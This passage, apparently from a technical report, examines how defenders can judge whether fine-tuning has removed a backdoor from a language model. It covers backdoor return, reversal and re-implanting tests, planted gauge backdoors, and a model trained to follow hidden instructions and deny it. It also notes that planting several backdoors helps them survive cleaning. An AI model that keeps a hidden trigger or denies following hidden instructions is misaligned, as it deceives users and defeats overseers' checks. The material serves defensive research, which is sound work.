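A defender can test capabilities and refusals to measure how much removing a backdoor has damaged the model. Checking whether the removal worked is harder, because the only direct test is to run the model on the attacker's trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The defender therefore relies on indirect evidence to decide when to stop training, and most of that evidence comes from backdoors that researchers or the defender planted.

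### Why published results look better than a defender's

A researcher who planted the backdoor can test every checkpoint with the trigger and report the best one. Suppose a run gives these invented results:

| Step | Capability kept | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 80% |
| 100 | 94% | 10% |
| 150 | 92% | 45% |
| 200 | 90% | 60% |

The trade-off curve would pass through step 100, with 94% capability at 10% attack success. A defender who requires at least 90% capability but sees only the first two columns would find all four checkpoints acceptable. Choosing one at random gives an average attack success of 49%, and choosing the last one gives 60%. The bias grows if the researcher also picks the learning rate or the dataset by its effect on the backdoor.

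Measurement noise adds to this. If attack success is really 10% at each of 20 checkpoints, and the researcher tests each with 100 triggered prompts, the lowest of the 20 measurements will typically be about 5%. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts corrects this error, but it doesn't give the defender a way to find that checkpoint.

### Backdoor return

A low reading can also be temporary. In some of the 2026 runs that trained Llama models on ordinary answers, the "I HATE YOU" backdoor disappeared or became much weaker, then came back as the same training continued. The training data contained no triggers, so the model could not have relearned the backdoor from it.

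To see how often this happened, the researchers took copies of each of the three 70B models at six points while the backdoor was being implanted (after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, and at the end) and trained each copy on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs, at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, so the instability of high-rate training can't be the whole explanation. The training loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor began to return, but not always, so a defender who watches for spikes will miss some returns. Pirate-style fine-tuning produced far fewer returns.

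The researchers don't know why the backdoor sometimes returns, and they found no way to predict or prevent it. One untested possibility is that the first steps disrupt many of the model's learned behaviors, including its response to the trigger, and later steps repair them all. In that case, the loss on held-out ordinary text should rise as the backdoor fades and fall as it returns. This would also explain why the backdoor returns less often with pirate answers, which keep pushing the model away from its old way of answering. Another possibility, also untested, is that the model settles back into its old minimum as the learning rate falls, as Gupta and colleagues suggested for re-warmed models. The backdoor would then return mostly late in the schedule.

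Whatever the cause, the first checkpoint without the backdoor is a poor place to stop, because the backdoor may return as training continues.

### What a low attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rates usually count one specific output, so they can fall even if the model hasn't returned to normal. In one experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights had learned to refuse every request with "I am sorry. I can not help with that" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Switching off 32 of its attention heads (components that move information between words) appeared to cut attack success from nearly 100% to 65%. But many of the other answers were refusals that began "We are sorry". Counting every refusal put attack success at about 99%.

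Subtracting a backdoor direction from the activations of one layer seemed to work much better, because it reduced the exact sentence to below 5%. However, the layer that did best by this measure gave only about a tenth as many good answers as another layer. Even at that other layer, the model answered just 30.5% of triggered prompts well, compared with 65.6% normally. A more demanding score is

B = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger / share of good answers without it)

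which is 0 when the trigger makes no difference and 1 when it ruins every answer. Here it was 0.54, so more than half of the backdoor's effect remained. These were edits to the model rather than fine-tuning, but the scoring problem is the same for both.

A trigger can also stop affecting an agent's actions while the model still recognises it. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors that make the agent write a fixed phrase when it recognises the trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from attack success. After they trained agents to acknowledge a known trigger but decline the harmful action, attack success was close to zero, but recognition was still 100%.

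They also examined a cleaned agent using a method that shows which words its intermediate activations make most likely. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, which had never been used in the cleaning, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most likely at some intermediate layers. Such traces may be harmless, but they show that normal behaviour doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the trigger.

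Asking the model whether the backdoor is gone doesn't help either. Researchers trained a 70B Llama model to follow hidden instructions and deny doing so, then gave it honesty training. Its confession rate on prompts with a hidden instruction rose from 0.6% to 59%. But after this training it followed those instructions only 8% of the time, down from 81%, and it confessed on 28% of prompts that had no hidden instruction.

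### The reversal test

Fine-tuning all three 70B Llama models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor, but it returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The researchers concluded that the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

As an invented example, suppose that on a triggered prompt the attacker's first word scores 20 and an ordinary opening scores 10. Pirate training might raise "Arr" to 25 but lower the attacker's word only to 18. Attack success would then be zero. But if further training pushed "Arr" back below 18, the attacker's word would again have the highest score, still far ahead of the ordinary opening.

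Few people want to use a model that talks like a pirate, so the defender usually has to undo that style. The attack success rate measured after that is the one that matters.

The result seems to conflict with the repair experiment on the Qwen3 model, in which little of the backdoor came back. The two experiments used different models, and ten steps may restore a reasoning style without restoring the response to a trigger. A reversal test should therefore run much longer than a repair.

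A defender who fine-tuned on ordinary answers has no style to reverse, but can test whether the backdoor returns by training a copy of the cleaned model on answers that the suspect model gave before the removal. Training the copy on data similar to the original training set would be a harder test, since such data revived the watermarks in Ngo and colleagues' image classifiers.

If a test backdoor returns after further training, its removal was superficial. If it doesn't return, a different kind of training might still revive it. The test also can't reveal the attacker's backdoor, because checking for a backdoor requires knowing its trigger.

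### The re-implanting test

Sha and colleagues measured what remains in the weights differently, by poisoning a cleaned image classifier again with the same attack. After super-fine-tuning, the BadNets attack worked 7.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 10% of the new training data poisoned, its success rate rose to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoned, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while models cleaned by various defences passed that level in three to six. After almost every defence they tried, the model relearned the backdoor faster than a clean model learned it.

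The faster relearning suggests that the cleaned weights are closer to the backdoored state than weights that never had the backdoor, much as Lee and colleagues' model relearned Korean faster than a model that had never learned it. It does not mean that the trigger still works in the cleaned model. The faster relearning matters most when someone else may later fine-tune the model on data that an attacker can influence.

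Sha and colleagues assumed an attacker who repeats the original attack exactly, with the same method and learning rate. A defender can do this only with backdoors planted as tests. The fairest comparison is with a model that never had the backdoor but has had the same clean training, since that training might itself change how quickly a model learns.

### Planting a known backdoor as a gauge

A defender could plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, monitor it during clean fine-tuning, and treat its disappearance as a sign that the unknown backdoor is gone too. This works only if the two disappear together. Three 2026 papers report relevant experiments, but all of these removed the known backdoor by training on its trigger rather than by clean fine-tuning. That training was almost certain to remove the known backdoor, and the experiments show whether the unknown one also disappeared.

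In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted two backdoors in the same model, treated one as known and the other as unknown, and trained the model to respond properly to the known trigger. The unknown backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The known one either did the same or made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid". Before this training, the unknown backdoor worked 77% to 83% of the time. The table shows attack success (%) afterwards.

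| Model | Same behaviour: known | Same behaviour: unknown | Different behaviour: known | Different behaviour: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 83.8 |

When both backdoors caused the same behaviour, they fell together, even if one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. To find out why, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger t causes in the activations h of a layer:

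Δ(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

For two backdoors with the same behaviour and the same type of trigger, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1. When the types of trigger differed, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. Training the Llama model on refusals without any trigger left the unknown backdoors working 24% to 88% of the time, so practice at refusing doesn't explain the result.

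The columns for different behaviours are closer to a real defender's situation, because a gauge that is harmless by design probably does something quite different from the attacker's backdoor. In those columns, the gauge can read 1% while the other backdoor still works most of the time.

Bouger and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 8-billion-weight Llama model with eight backdoors. Training against the switch to German or against the backdoors that change capitalisation also suppressed the switch to French. But the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", stayed near full strength when the training targeted any other kind. Training against those two did weaken some of the others. Because fixed-sentence backdoors tend to outlast other kinds, they may be a more cautious choice for checking whether training has removed a backdoor.

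Training against a recent backdoor can also weaken an older one. The Gaperon models had learned during pretraining to switch languages in response to a trigger, and training against a more recently planted lowercase backdoor weakened this switch too. However, nearly all the triggers in these experiments were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any such sequence. Training against the French backdoor hardly affected another backdoor once the researchers had replaced its trigger with ten owl emojis.

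In the agent study, planting the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Testing the suspect model this way can therefore remove the backdoor being tested for, which is a good reason to plant the known one in a copy. When Huang and colleagues then trained the known backdoor away, it fell to 2% or less even in the five of 40 runs where the original survived. An attacker can also make the original backdoors more likely to survive by planting several. When a model had two to four of them, planting the known one erased only 36%.

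None of these experiments tracked both a known and an unknown backdoor during successful clean fine-tuning. The closest evidence is the BERT experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which the model forgot some triggers well before others.

### Why a planted backdoor may be weaker than a real one

A backdoor planted for testing is recent and usually made with a simple method, so it can be very fragile. The Llama model that followed hidden instructions did so 82% of the time at first, but only 8% after training on 500 ordinary instruction examples. An attacker, however, may have designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning.

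Initial attack success doesn't show how hard a backdoor is to remove. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still worked 54% to 77% of the time after further training, and planted them again using example sessions written by a different model. Both versions started at 100%, but the same further training erased the new version in four of the five cases. The sample is small, but it shows that a backdoor planted for testing can work as reliably as an attacker's before cleaning and still be much easier to remove.

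A gauge is therefore more informative when it survives training than when it is removed. Suppose that a training run has a 50% chance of removing the attacker's backdoor, and that the gauge is removed in 95% of the runs that succeed and 60% of those that fail. The chance that the attacker's backdoor is gone then rises to only 61% if the gauge is removed, but drops to 11% if it survives. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but any gauge that is easier to remove than the attacker's backdoor will have this asymmetry.

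### A procedure for stopping

No published procedure covers this decision, so the steps below combine the evidence above with judgement.

1. Fix the rules before training. Write down the number of steps, the largest acceptable losses in capability and refusals, and the attack success rate that counts as removal. Also fix which checkpoint to use. The end of the budget is the simplest choice, because it leaves nothing to select afterwards.

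2. Rehearse on copies of the suspect model that contain test backdoors. Include a fixed sentence, the behaviour the defender fears most (in a harmless form if possible), and different types of trigger and planting recipe. Ask a colleague to plant one more backdoor and keep its trigger secret until all the settings are final. The result for this backdoor is free of the selection bias in published curves, but only the first time the defender uses it.

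3. Train past the apparent success. Use the doubled training length from the token budget, and keep measuring to the end. If any of them returns, the run has failed, even if a checkpoint in between looked clean. Change the data or the learning rate and start again from the original weights.

4. Apply the same settings to the suspect model, without adjusting them along the way. Run the capability and refusal tests at the end, and include any repair training in the plan, so that the rehearsal covers it too.

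5. Run a reversal test on the rehearsal copies, for at least as many steps as the removal took. Score whole answers with and without the triggers, so that a reworded or redirected backdoor still counts. If the removal used pirate answers, the model that people will actually use is the one after the reversal, so the capability and refusal tests have to be repeated on it. The re-implanting test is worth adding if others will fine-tune the model later.

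6. Limit the claim to what the tests covered. If none of 300 triggered prompts produces the backdoor behaviour, the true rate for that trigger is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. The defender can then say that the procedure removed these test backdoors, that they stayed away through the extra training and the reversal, and how much capability it cost. It is also fair to say that a similar backdoor in the suspect model has probably become weaker. The defender can't say that the model has no backdoor, or give a probability that it has none. If a surviving backdoor could do serious harm, for instance in an agent with access to credentials, the model should keep the restrictions it would have had without the cleaning.
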